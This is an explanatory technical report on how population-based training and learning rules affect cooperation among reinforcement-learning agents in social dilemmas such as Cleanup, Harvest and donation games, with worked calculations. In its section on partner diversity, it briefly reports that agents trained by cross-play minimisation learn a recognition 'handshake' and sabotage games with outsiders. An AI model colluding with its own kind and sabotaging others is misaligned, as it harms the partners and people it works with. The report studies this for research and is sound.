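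But cooperators would still lose out if the system selected on Elo ratings. In the soccer system's formula, a rating depends on who scored more in a match, and one side gains exactly as many rating points as the other loses. A defector that meets a cooperator earns 3 against −1 and wins. Two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn nothing, but both games are draws, so the ratings don't reflect that cooperators do better together. Matching every agent with its own copies made cooperators take over when selection used payoffs, but it would have no effect with ratings because every game would be a draw. For a social dilemma, switching from payoffs to ratings could matter more than any change to the copying rule.

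Mutation also means something different in PBT. In the evolutionary models, a mutation turns a cooperator into a defector or the reverse, and is usually rare. PBT alters the settings that control learning, and every agent's strategy then changes continually as it learns. The two kinds of change could push cooperation in different directions, so the mutation rate in a theorem has no direct counterpart in the algorithm.

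Implementations of PBT differ in when agents copy. When each agent copies in its own time, the process resembles one-at-a-time updating. But Li, Dalibard and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training*, describe previous implementations as synchronised, and Doulazmi and colleagues rank all their agents at the same moment. In Wu and Wang's simulations of whole-population learning, cooperators survived only with simultaneous updating, so two faithful implementations of PBT could preserve different amounts of cooperation.

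### What researchers use in 2025 and 2026

The Capture the Flag and soccer systems are now seven or eight years old. Much recent work uses PBT for its original purpose, tuning the training of agents that never interact. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) apply it to language models learning to solve puzzles and use software tools, and note that such uses are still uncommon. They train eight copies of a model in parallel and score each on a fixed set of validation tasks.

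Xu and colleagues use a more cautious copying rule than truncation. Only learners in the bottom quarter, usually two of the eight, can change. If such a learner trails the best one by a moderate margin, it keeps its weights and only its settings change. If it trails by a larger margin, it copies a donor, which may be a current leader or a version saved earlier in training. They wanted to avoid reacting to noise in small validation sets and to preserve variety.

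Developers want to copy winners because doing so can raise scores. On a set of logic puzzles, eight learners averaged 77.6% with PBT and 75.4% when they trained independently. When the researchers deliberately began with poor settings, the learners averaged 76.4% with PBT and 40.9% without it. Copying alone, without changing any settings, still reached 70.1%. Since no learner's score depends on what the others do, this kind of training can't create or destroy cooperation between them.

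Selection would rarely favour cooperation in populations this small, even if the learners did interact and copied only their neighbours. Under Allen and Nowak's formula for death-birth updating, selection favours cooperation among eight agents on a ring only if the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds 3. If each agent has four neighbours, no ratio is high enough.

Doulazmi and colleagues come closest to using a local comparison pool. They found that frequent copying across the population made agents too similar, and divided 32 agents into four sub-populations of eight. They rank the agents within each sub-population, and the two worst copy the two best. The next two worst can be replaced by better agents from other sub-populations. The sub-populations also copy at different intervals, and the longest interval is 50 times the shortest.

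These agents learn to control simulated bodies and don't interact, but a developer could easily add games within each sub-population. Adding games wouldn't necessarily protect cooperation, because the migration step selects the highest scorers from other sub-populations, and in a mostly cooperative sub-population the highest scorer would be a defector.

In some recent systems the members do affect each other. *PopuLoRA* (2026) trains a population of teachers, which write problems, and a population of students, which try to solve them. Each member is a small set of adjustments to one shared language model. The original algorithm copies weights unchanged, but PopuLoRA's replacement step mutates and combines the adjustments. Teachers responded to the students by writing increasingly complex problems, and the average member did better on coding and mathematics tests than a model trained alone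 with the same amount of computing. But teachers and students have different roles, and neither gives up some of its own reward to benefit the other, as a cooperator does in a donation game.

*Evolving Many Worlds* (2026) applies the same copying step to whole simulated worlds, each containing several learning agents. It ranks the worlds by how novel and varied their behaviour is and replaces the lowest-scoring ones with altered copies of better ones. All the agents in a world are copied together, so they continue to interact with each other. If the score were the total payoff in a donation game, selection would favour cooperative worlds, although defection could still spread within each world through learning.

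### Populations in which nobody is overwritten

Researchers also use "population-based" for methods that collect a varied set of partners or opponents and train an agent with or against them. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term for keeping a pool of earlier policies and training the current one against a sample from it. One example is league training, in which some agents train to be strong all-round players and others specialise in finding the all-round players' weaknesses.

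The drone-racing system in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works similarly. In each round of training, only one agent learns. Its opponents are earlier versions of itself three quarters of the time, and otherwise come from a fixed league of 20 policies.

For cooperative tasks, the aim is usually an agent that can work with partners it has never met. Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, describe several ways to produce suitable training partners, and call them all population-based training:

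- **Fictitious co-play** adds saved versions from earlier in the partners' training, so that the learner also meets less skilled partners.
- **Maximum-entropy populations** give partners an extra reward for making the population's behaviour more varied.
- **Cross-play minimisation** rewards partners for doing well with copies of themselves and badly with the rest of the population.

These methods never replace an agent with a copy of a better one. They have no replacement graph, so the theorems about where copies land don't apply. Cooperation can still fail for other reasons. Under cross-play minimisation, agents can learn to recognise their own kind by a sort of handshake and sabotage the game with anyone else. This comes directly from the reward, and there is no copying rule that could be changed to fix it.

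Learning without replacement can also resemble selection. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 200,000 agents that met random partners and learned from each game without copying one another. The update for a simple gradient learner has the same form as the replicator equation, which describes how successful strategies spread through a population. The agent becomes more likely to choose actions that earn more than its average, so it can learn to defect even if no defector replaces a cooperator.

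*PolicyEvolve* is an intermediate case. Ratings determine which programs in its shared pool have descendants, but a new program doesn't have to take over an old one's place or its partners.

### A training run that would fit the theory

None of the systems above combines a social dilemma with fixed neighbours and whole-population overwriting. A run would need five features to match the model in which global copying removes the advantage of local interaction:

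1. Each agent has a fixed position and always plays the same few neighbours.
2. The game is a real dilemma, in which helping a neighbour lowers the helper's own score.
3. Selection uses each agent's own total payoff, not a team result or a rating based on who beat whom.
4. Any agent can be overwritten by a copy of any other.
5. The copy takes over the old agent's position and neighbours, and keeps its parent's strategy long enough for selection to act on it.

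A developer could build this from existing parts. Suppose 32 agents, the size of the soccer population, stand on a ring and play a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. One version uses death-birth updating. The benefit-to-cost ratio of 3 is above the threshold of 2.14, so weak selection favours cooperation. In the other, all remaining agents compete for each empty place, and cooperators have an average disadvantage of 1.10 per game. The agents, game and matchmaking would be the same in both, so any difference in cooperation would come from the copying rule.

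Replacing the payoff-based competition with truncation would bring the experiment closer to ordinary PBT, and so would letting the agents learn between rounds, but with either change the theorems would no longer predict the outcome. It would make sense to add the changes separately, because a run that included both from the start couldn't show whether selection or learning had caused the agents to defect.

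## Population-based training in social dilemmas

The closest published experiment scored agents individually in social dilemmas and let agents overwrite others anywhere in the population, but it had no fixed neighbours. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, used population-based training (PBT) to train agents in two games where selfish play leaves everyone worse off. Plain PBT produced almost no cooperation. Agents cooperated when the researchers let selection shape the agents' internal rewards and also changed either who played whom or how many players shared the same internal rewards.

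### Cleanup and Harvest

In both games, five players are on a map for 1,000 steps. Players see only the area around them and earn 1 point for each apple they collect.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, and a river elsewhere on the map slowly fills with waste. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and beyond a certain level they stop growing. Each game starts beyond that level, so nobody can earn anything until someone leaves the field to clean the river. Cleaning earns no points, and the resulting apples go to whoever is in the field.

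In Harvest, the apples are already there, and players are tempted to take too many. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) report in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* that a new apple appears in an empty spot with probability 5% per step if three or more apples remain within two squares, 2% if two remain, 0.5% if one remains, and zero if none remain. A player who takes the last apple in a patch therefore destroys the patch for the rest of the game.

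Players in both games can also fine each other, which takes 1 point from the sender and 50 from the target. To check that the games were social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues forced some agents to cooperate and others to defect, and compared their scores in groups with different numbers of each.

### Giving selection something to work on

Wang and colleagues trained 50 agents, drawing five for each game and running 500 games in parallel. An agent's fitness was a moving average of its own score, in which each new game had a weight of 0.001. That removes about as much noise as averaging 2,000 independent games, so even a small advantage for defectors should show up in the ranking. Each agent trained for 4 million steps, or about 4,000 games, before selection could act on it.

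Agents in some conditions also had a second, very small neural network, the reward network. It gave the agent extra reward during learning, depending on how all five players were doing:

extra reward = v₁·max(0, w₁·f + b₁) + v₂·max(0, w₂·f + b₂)

Here f lists the five players' recent scores, with the agent's own first. Points lose half their weight about every 27 steps. The other symbols stand for 14 numbers that change only through copying and mutation. If they are all positive, an agent's extra reward rises when other players eat apples. The extra reward affects what an agent learns but not its fitness, which counts only apples and fines.

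The researchers compared individual reward networks, which each belonged to one agent, with shared ones. The shared networks formed a separate population, and all five players in a game used the same network, drawn from that population for each game. Training still selected the policy networks, which chose the players' actions, by individual score, but it selected the shared reward networks by the five players' combined score.

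The experiments also compared random and assortative matchmaking. Random matchmaking drew any five agents. Assortative matchmaking ranked agents by how cooperatively they had recently behaved and put agents of similar rank in the same game. In Cleanup, the ranking used the number of steps an agent had spent cleaning in its last game. In Harvest, it used how far an agent's score had fallen below the average.

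### Which combinations worked

The table shows the total reward of all five players at the end of training.

| Reward network | Matchmaking | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain PBT) | Random | Near 0 | About 400 |
| None | Assortative | Same as plain PBT | Same as plain PBT |
| Individual | Random | No better than plain PBT | Moderately better |
| Individual | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
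| Shared | Random | Very high | Very high |

A total of 400 in Harvest is 80 apples per player, which is what players get if they all strip the map as fast as they can.

A simplified version of Cleanup helps explain these results. Suppose a player who cleans gives up 20 apples it could have picked, but makes 50 extra apples grow, which all five players share equally. A lone cleaner gets 10 of these, so it loses 10 overall, while each of the other four gains 10. If all five clean, each gains 30. In Hamilton's rule, the cost is 10 and the benefit to others is 40, so selection favours cleaning if relatedness is above a quarter.

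When each of 50 agents has its own reward network and partners are matched at random, relatedness is −1/49. An agent whose network leads it to clean ends up 10.8 apples behind the others' average, so selection removes that network. Wang and colleagues likewise say that individual networks tended to evolve toward selfishness.

They don't explain the moderate improvement in Harvest, but fining may have contributed, since agents with individual networks fined each other more than agents with the better type of shared network did. The sender of a fine loses 1 point and the average of the other 49 agents falls by 1.02, so fining very slightly improves the sender's relative position. It can also discourage overharvesting. Hughes and colleagues found that one agent with a built-in dislike of falling behind could make a group of five harvest sustainably by fining the others.

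The failure of assortative matchmaking without reward networks is the most surprising, because perfect sorting should raise relatedness well above a quarter. If 20 of the 50 agents cleaned reliably, the ranking would put them in four groups of their own. But probably no agents cleaned reliably, because they learned only from their own points, and cleaning earns none. Under assortative matchmaking, cleaning brings better partners in the next game, which can be up to 1,000 steps later. The learning algorithm discounted rewards by 1% per step, so a reward 1,000 steps away had less than a twenty-thousandth of its value. Selection could have favored cleaning over that timescale, but agents had about 4,000 games in which to unlearn the habit before selection could act.

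**Individual networks, assortative matchmaking.** Reward networks solve this problem because learning can't change them. If an agent inherits a network that rewards it for other players' apples, learning strengthens its tendency to clean instead of weakening it. Matchmaking then pairs it with agents that behave similarly, so selection can favour the network even though agents still compete on individual scores.

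**Shared networks, random matchmaking.** All five players have the same reward network, so a network that encourages cleaning is never used in the same game as a selfish one. In the simplified example, it raises the group's total by 150 if it makes everyone clean. Wang and colleagues interpret this as selection between groups, but it can equally be seen as perfect assortment between reward networks. Scoring the group may not have been necessary, because selecting on the players' average individual score would have given the same ranking, as with Waibel, Keller and Floreano's cloned robots.

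The experiment didn't test group scoring on players with different reward networks, so it doesn't show whether group scoring could work without a shared one.

Performance also depended on which rewards the reward networks used. The successful versions in the table used rewards that players had already received, while an alternative version used rewards that players expected to receive. With sharing, the alternative still beat plain PBT, but training was less stable and scores were generally lower, probably because it couldn't help until agents had learned to predict their rewards well.

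The two games also produced different preferences. In Cleanup, one of the two final weights, v₁ and v₂, ended up close to zero, and Wang and colleagues suggest that simply valuing other players' rewards was enough. In Harvest, both weights were large but had opposite signs. The researchers think agents may have needed a more complicated preference to keep others from taking too many apples.

### Can we blame selection for the defection?

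Plain PBT ended in defection, as the theory of random matchmaking predicts. This is weak evidence for the theory, because agents in these games also defect when nothing is copied. Hughes and colleagues trained ordinary selfish learners without selection and found that they failed in both games. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) also trained groups of agents together without copying, for a billion steps each. In their version of Cleanup, only agents trained on the group's average reward did significantly better than random ones.

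Learning had therefore probably left little cooperation for PBT to destroy. The scores of zero in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest are what we would expect from uniformly selfish players, so we can infer little from them about whether copying did further harm. A better test would start with agents that keep cooperating when they learn without copying, and then switch copying on.

The shared-network condition comes close to that test. Policy networks still competed on individual scores, and their partners were random. A policy that responded weakly to the shared reward, and so cleaned less than its partners, should have collected more apples and been more likely to be copied. Cooperation lasted anyway, probably because each new copy kept training with a reward that favoured cooperation, and this training outweighed selection for selfish policies. If so, cooperation can survive even when the most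 selfish agents are copied across a whole population, as long as learning favours cooperation strongly enough.

Wang and colleagues compared different kinds of matchmaking and different units of selection, but never limited how far a copy could travel, so the study doesn't show whether local copying would have done better than global copying. The successful conditions raised assortment through matchmaking and sharing, which supports the general claim that assortment matters, but not the specific claim about networks.

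There is also little information about how much the results would vary between training runs. The error bars show variation among the agents in a population, and those agents aren't independent, since they copy each other and learn by playing each other. The gap between success and failure is probably too large to be chance, but smaller differences, such as the improvement from individual networks in Harvest, are less certain.

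### Other experiments with selection

In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2018), the size of a local population depends on how well its members do. The researchers spread 960 agents over 60 copies of a game, which they call islands. The agents belonged either to one species or to four species of 240, and every member of a species used the same neural network. After each game, more members of a species moved to the islands where its members had earned most. The researchers note that fitness is relative to the whole set of islands, which biologists call hard selection.

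In Leibo and colleagues' Allelopathy game, players eat two kinds of shrub, each of which suppresses the other's growth. A player earns more by eating the same kind repeatedly. In one version, the common shrub is worth at most 8 points and the rare one at most 250. Players that specialise in the rare shrub do much better, but they benefit when others eat the common one, so the researchers call this version a social dilemma. Rewards were higher with four species than with one, both per player and in total.

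This shows that a division of labour can develop alongside global comparison, but it is only weak evidence on whether global copying harms cooperation. Each species always had 240 members, so a species that did badly could leave an island but couldn't be replaced by a more successful one. The dilemma may also have had little effect on the result, since four species had a similar advantage when both shrubs were equally common and valuable and neither role was worse than the other. The researchers' explanation is that separate networks can each learn one role, while a single network has to learn both roles and when to switch between them.

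Mintz and Fu (2024), in *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, come closer to combining learning with ordinary replacement. Their agents learn whether to contribute to a public good. At every step, each agent has a fixed chance of dying, and the offspring of another member replaces it. Parents come from anywhere in the group, and an extra point of average payoff makes an agent 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. In the game where they varied the death rate, more frequent replacement either raised contributions or made no difference, depending on how much agents explored. If global selection always hurt cooperation, we would expect the opposite. But some of their games made contributing worthwhile for the individual, so the result doesn't show that selection helps in a true dilemma. Everyone in the group also played together, so there was no local structure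 for copying to disrupt.

The most direct evidence about how far copies travel comes from agents that don't learn. *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon et al., 2024) simulated up to 2,500 agents foraging on a 100 by 100 grid. Each agent's neural network stayed fixed for life. Agents with enough energy could reproduce, and their offspring inherited slightly altered weights. Agents could also feed a neighbour, which transferred energy without creating any.

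The simulations made life harder for young agents, for example by letting them get less energy from each plant. Feeding became more common where it did more to lengthen the lives of the young, and parents directed more of it to their own offspring. In one repeated set of simulations, agents could no longer recognise their offspring. In another, offspring appeared at random places on the grid instead of beside their parents. Both changes weakened the link between the benefit of feeding and how much of it evolved, but random placement weakened it considerably more.

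This fits the theory that where offspring are placed matters, since both cases used the same kind of neural networks, environment and reproduction. But part of the effect may have a simpler cause than a loss of assortment. Agents can feed only those on adjacent squares, so a parent has little chance to help offspring that appear far away. In a donation game on a fixed network, by contrast, every agent always has partners it can help, and random placement changes only who they are.

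No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied how far trained weights travel in a social dilemma. Two recent papers come near it:

- *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* divides 64 learning agents into eight communities of genetically identical agents and varies the share of links between communities. With rewards that count the payoffs of relatives, agents cooperated more when most links stayed inside a community. The paper calls the proportion of outside links "dispersal", but no agent is copied or moved, so it tests who plays whom.
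- *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives learning agents on a grid the option of copying the best strategy in their neighbourhood. When agents could also choose to persist with what they were doing, cooperation lasted in settings where it had previously disappeared. Here copying is always local, and agents learn when to use it.

The missing experiment wouldn't be technically difficult. *Signal Propagation in a Gradient-Based and Evolutionary Learning System* (2021) describes networks that train on a ring and exchange updates with neighbours one or two places away. Those networks learn to generate data and to detect generated data, so they don't face a social dilemma. But a similar system could train agents on one and compare copying only from nearby agents with copying from anywhere in the population.

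### What each remedy costs

Assortative matchmaking needs a reliable sign of who cooperates. Wang and colleagues could read cleaning directly from the game, but they point out that such signals usually aren't available. For Harvest, they instead used a low score as a sign of restraint, so an agent that is bad at finding apples, or has just been fined, also looks cooperative. Selection could also favour agents that imitate the signal. If the system counts cleaning actions, for example, an agent might get better partners by cleaning where there is little waste to remove.

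Reward networks require information about every player's rewards. Wang and colleagues gave them perfect knowledge of the other players' rewards, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Agents may still need this information after training, because each one also used its latest extra reward as an input when choosing what to do. Agents deployed among strangers whose rewards were private would lack information they had learned to rely on.

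Rewarding a whole group makes it harder to tell which members deserve the credit. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where one agent does something useful while another gets in the way, and because both receive the same reward, neither can tell which action earned it. In the Melting Pot tests, Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained on group reward did worse overall than selfish ones, though they did better in Cleanup.

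The shared reward networks avoid much of this problem. Policies still learn partly from their own points, and only the choice between reward networks depends on the group's total. That total also measures a shared network's quality fairly clearly. If the five players' scores vary independently, adding them up multiplies the network's average effect by five but the noise by only about 2.2. The drawback is that each game tests one reward network instead of five.

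Cooperative agents can also be easy to exploit. Hughes and colleagues gave agents a built-in dislike of getting ahead of others, and groups of five such agents learned to keep the river clean, with two of them doing most of the cleaning. This worked only if a large proportion of the population had the same trait. In some of the Melting Pot games, agents trained on group reward did well with their training partners but poorly with unfamiliar ones, because they had learned only to cooperate and defectors could exploit them. Shared reward networks could produce the same weakness, since every agent trains with partners that have the same preferences.

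Fines protect cooperators better but waste a lot of reward. In Harvest, Hughes and colleagues found that agents with an aversion to earning less than others preserved the apples by fining those who took too many. Groups of these agents collected far more apples than groups of selfish agents, but lost much of the gain to the fines.

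## How learning changes the prediction

In the spatial models, a cooperator keeps cooperating until a copy of another agent replaces it. A trained agent may change its behaviour thousands of times before it is replaced. With training, cooperation therefore depends on what agents learn as well as on which agents are copied, and learning can favour cooperation while selection works against it, or the reverse.

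### Selection and learning in one equation

George Price, who was trying to rederive Hamilton's work on kin selection, found an equation that separates the two effects. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses it to describe natural selection and machine learning in the same terms, and writes it as

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w·Δθ)

Here θ is a policy's trait, such as its probability of cooperating, θ̄ is the population average of θ, and w is the number of copies a policy leaves divided by the average number. Δθ is how much the trait has changed between the original policy and its copies by the next count. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second includes the effect of learning.

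Suppose two policies are equally common. One cooperates with probability 0.8 and leaves 0.8 copies on average, while the other cooperates with probability 0.4 and leaves 1.2. The more cooperative policy's share falls from 50% to 40%, so selection lowers average cooperation from 0.60 to 0.56. The final level of cooperation depends on what the agents learn between rounds of selection.

| What learning does | Effect of selection | Effect of learning | New average |
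|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.04 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Adds 0.05 to both policies | −0.04 | +0.05 | 0.61 |
| Takes 0.05 from both policies | −0.04 | −0.05 | 0.51 |
| Adds 0.10 to the more cooperative policy only | −0.04 | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| Adds 0.10 to the less cooperative policy only | −0.04 | +0.06 | 0.62 |

The last two rows differ because the equation weights what each agent learns by the number of copies it leaves. In a social dilemma, the less cooperative agents usually leave more copies, so what they learn affects the prediction most.

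The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds for any population. We can't use it to predict the next round unless we know how payoffs and learning will respond to the new mix of policies.

### How often copying interrupts learning

Selection acts once per round of copying, but agents can learn from every game. If learning adds 0.0005 to average cooperation per game and each round of copying removes 0.04, the two effects cancel when copying happens every 80 games. Average cooperation falls by 0.03 per round if copying happens every 20 games, and rises by 0.06 per round if it happens every 200.

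Real training runs leave much more time than this. Agents in Capture the Flag played at least 1,000 games between changes, and those of Wang and colleagues played about 4,000 before selection could act on them. We should therefore expect learning to decide the outcome where it pushes clearly in one direction, and selection to matter more where learning is slow or several policies are equally good for the learner. Researchers could test this inference from the equation by recording how much each agent cooperates just before and after every copying event.

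Learning also affects how much selection can change average cooperation. Frank shows that the selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of w against it. In the example, the variance is 0.04 and the slope is −1. If learning moves both policies halfway towards a cooperation level of 0.9, 0.8 becomes 0.85 and 0.4 becomes 0.65. The new average is 0.73, and the variance falls to about a quarter of what it was. If the agents instead move halfway towards 0.1, the average drops to 0.33 and the variance falls by the same amount. In both cases, the lower variance makes the selection term smaller in the next round, provided the slope stays the same.

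### Why clusters don't help a selfish learner

When copying is local, cooperators in a cluster do well and their copies spread, but a selfish learner in the same cluster learns to defect. Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, and a cooperator on a ring has a cooperator on each side. It earns 4, which is more than any defector at the edge of the cluster earns, but it would earn 6 by defecting. Defecting earns it 2 more whatever its neighbours do, so a selfish learner learns to defect even in the best position for a cooperator.

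Bouteiller and colleagues point out that a simple gradient learner is like a population of fixed strategies. All the members of this imaginary population face the same partners, so it is well-mixed even if the learner has only two neighbours.

For policies that ignore what their partners do, selfish learning is therefore less favourable to cooperation than local copying. Where local copying favours cooperation, more frequent copying could even preserve cooperation that learning would otherwise erode. Copying across the whole population does not have this effect, because it favours defection, as selfish learning does.

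Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025), in *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners of this kind on a 100 by 100 grid. The agents used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation, and each agent knew only its own last action. Some cooperation survived at every temptation to defect that the researchers tried, whereas under many fixed copying rules it quickly disappears. They attribute this to agents learning that nobody earns anything when everyone defects. The payoffs may also have helped. Against a defector, an agent earned zero whether it cooperated or defected, so an agent surrounded by defectors had no reason to prefer defecting, whereas in a donation game defecting would save it c each time.

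In other runs the agents learned when to copy their best-scoring neighbour and when to try moving to an empty square. This learning nearly wiped out cooperation. The agents that moved were mostly defectors, and they entered clusters of cooperators, who then copied them. Cooperation survived mainly when movement was slow and about 60% of the squares were occupied, roughly the density at which occupied squares begin to form a connected path across the grid.

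The option to keep the same strategy helped cooperation because the agents that chose it formed a barrier around the copiers, so the copiers had fewer successful defectors to copy. Agents in PBT do not have this option, because the algorithm decides when they copy.

### Learning on networks without copying

Agents are more likely to cooperate if they can see what their partners did before. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, August 2026) reports an experiment with 32 agents on a network. Each agent trained its own neural network by deep Q-learning, and no agent copied another. They played a donation game with a benefit five times the cost, rescaled to suit the neural networks. Each agent played randomly chosen neighbours and saw only the last action of the neighbour it was about to play.

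The researchers generated 100 networks of each of three types and ran each for 100,000 rounds. Mutual defection was more common when the average path between two agents was short.

| Type of network | Mutual defection with long paths | Mutual defection with short paths |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs with many links | At most 60%, above 3 links | Over 80% in many networks, below 2.5 links |
| Four neighbours on average, some links rewired | Below 60%, above 3.5 links | Up to more than 90%, below 3 links |
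| Links placed at random | Varied | Over 80% in all but one network, below 2.5 links |

Density mattered too. Most random networks with more than a fifth of all possible links, only about six neighbours per agent, ended in complete mutual defection. Up to 60% of games on the better networks also ended in mutual defection, so these results don't show that sparse networks reliably produce cooperation.

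Son and colleagues give two explanations. First, an agent with few neighbours soon meets the same one again, so it can learn that a partner punishes defection. Second, defection takes longer to spread where paths between agents are long. The rewired networks support the second explanation, because rewiring shortened paths without changing the average number of neighbours. But rewiring also breaks up groups of agents that are all neighbours of each other, which could be part of the cause.

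Having few neighbours helps cooperators here because they meet the same partners again. It also helps them under local copying, but there the reason is that a cooperator helps fewer neighbours and still has one more cooperating neighbour than a defector does. By coincidence, a benefit of five times the cost is exactly the death-birth threshold for 32 agents with four neighbours each, so copying theory would predict no advantage for either cooperators or defectors on the regular networks. The difference matters for AI training because copying across the whole population removes the advantage of the extra cooperating neighbour but needn't stop partners from meeting again.

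*Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Zhang and Zhao, October 2026) shows that learning can also create clusters without benefiting the population. Zhang and Zhao placed 448 cooperators and 192 defectors on a ring of 64 patches. Cooperators produced a resource that all agents consumed, and crowding was penalized. The agents learned only where to move and couldn't switch between cooperating and defecting, so the experiment doesn't test whether cooperation survives.

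After training, the researchers froze the policies and measured how the agents behaved. When only the cooperators had learned, they gathered in dense clusters around the richest patches, and the population's total payoff was about 1,760, compared with about 2,200 under random movement. Clustering had increased the losses from crowding far more than the gains from the resource. Penalizing agents during training for the crowding they imposed on others recovered much of the lost payoff.

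### When agents answer their partners

Most of the policies so far cooperate or defect regardless of what their partners do. Tit-for-tat, the best-known alternative, cooperates in the first round and then repeats its partner's last action. Biologists call cooperation sustained this way direct reciprocity.

Suppose two agents play the donation game repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability δ that they play another. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ). Two agents using tit-for-tat always cooperate and earn (b − c)/(1 − δ) each. An agent that always defects against tit-for-tat earns b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat therefore does better against its own kind than a defector does if

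(b − c)/(1 − δ) > b

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives b − c > b − bδ, or

δ > c/b

With b = 3 and c = 1, the game has to continue with a probability of more than a third. Son and colleagues calculate a threshold of 0.2, also equal to c/b, for their learners when facing tit-for-tat. Their δ is the discount rate, or how much a learner values the next reward compared with the current one.

The condition doesn't include a network or a copying rule. Unconditional cooperators need other cooperators around them because they help everyone equally. Tit-for-tat directs most of its help to partners that help it back, and each copy does the same wherever it is in the population. If nearly everyone uses tit-for-tat, a lone defector does worse than the rest even when partners are random and copying is population-wide.

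Suppose the six cooperators present on the ring of 12 agents after one round of whole-population copying (agents 1 to 4, 7 and 9) use tit-for-tat instead, and each game lasts ten rounds. Two of them playing each other now earn 20 each, but a defector still gets only 3 from exploiting one of them.

| Cooperators' strategy | Cooperators' average | Defectors' average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
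| Always cooperate, one round | 1 | 3 | 6 (defector 8) |
| Always cooperate, ten rounds | 10 | 30 | 60 (defector 8) |
| Tit-for-tat, ten rounds | 19 | 3 | 40 (agents 2 and 3) |

The copies at 7 and 9 still do badly, but each loses only 2 in total because it stops helping its neighbours after the first round. The next agents to be copied are now reciprocators from the original block.

PBT's scoring can undo this advantage. Suppose 20 of 100 agents use tit-for-tat, and the algorithm ranks all agents by their score in one ten-round game with a random partner, then overwrites the bottom 20 with copies of the top 20. About eight tit-for-tat agents remain, the same as for unconditional cooperators. The few tit-for-tat agents that met each other earned 20 instead of 2, but this doesn't change the ranking.

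If each agent instead plays all 99 others, tit-for-tat agents average 3.0 and defectors average 0.6. All 20 tit-for-tat agents then rank at the top, and their number doubles. Playing more games hurts unconditional cooperators, but it can make selection favour reciprocators such as tit-for-tat if each agent has enough different partners.

Elo ratings would be even worse, because they depend on who beat whom. Tit-for-tat never outscores its partner in a game. It draws against other tit-for-tat players and loses slightly to defectors, so Elo would rank it below the defectors.

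### Getting reciprocity started

Tit-for-tat can resist defectors when it is common, but a lone reciprocator always loses to them. It pays c in its first round with every partner and has nobody to cooperate with afterwards. In a large population with random partners, tit-for-tat comes out ahead only when its share x satisfies

x > c(1 − δ)/[δ(b − c)]

The table uses b = 3 and c = 1.

| Probability of another round | Average rounds per game | Share of tit-for-tat needed |
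|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.5% |

In a population of 32 playing ten-round games, whole-population copying spreads reciprocators if there are at least three of them and removes them if there are fewer.

A little assortment also helps reciprocity spread when it is rare. Suppose a rare reciprocator plays copies of itself in a share m of its games and defectors in the rest. Its average payoff is 20m − (1 − m), which is positive if m is above 1/21, or about 5%. An unconditional cooperator needs m to be above 1/3. A developer who wants cooperation could therefore combine long games with a small amount of matching between copies, which would interfere much less with training than making copies play mostly each other.

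Learning alone often fails to produce reciprocity. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, trained pairs of selfish agents that remembered both players' last actions. Games lasted 20 rounds on average, and the agents began as if they had both just cooperated. They could have learned tit-for-tat, but they cooperated reliably only when the payoffs were changed to make cooperating the better choice in every round, which meant the game was no longer a dilemma.

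The researchers explain why selection can succeed where learning in pairs fails. In an evolving population of defectors, a rare reciprocator may meet another, and their long cooperation can make up for what they lose against defectors. In a pair, each agent can learn only from its partner, and if that partner defects, learning to cooperate brings no reward.

A partner that already reciprocates can change what an agent learns. Lerer and Peysakhovich built an agent that worked like tit-for-tat in Coins, a game in which two players collect coins and each loses points when the other takes a coin of their colour. The agent estimated how much its partner had gained by not cooperating, then defected for long enough to cancel the gain. Selfish learners learned to cooperate when paired with this agent, but learned to exploit a partner that always cooperated.

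A large and varied population may supply such partners by chance. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2022), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, simulated 1,000 gradient learners that did not copy each other. Each began with random probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. When the agents stayed in fixed pairs, most ended up defecting. When each agent got a random new partner from the whole population after every learning step, all eventually learned to cooperate.

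Payoffs first fell as most agents learned to defect. A few agents still rewarded cooperation and punished defection, and they became more cooperative and forgiving once defection was common. They gave defectors a reason to cooperate, and cooperation spread through the population. Nowak and Sigmund had seen a similar sequence in a model where successful strategies were copied, so the recovery doesn't seem to depend on gradient-based learning.

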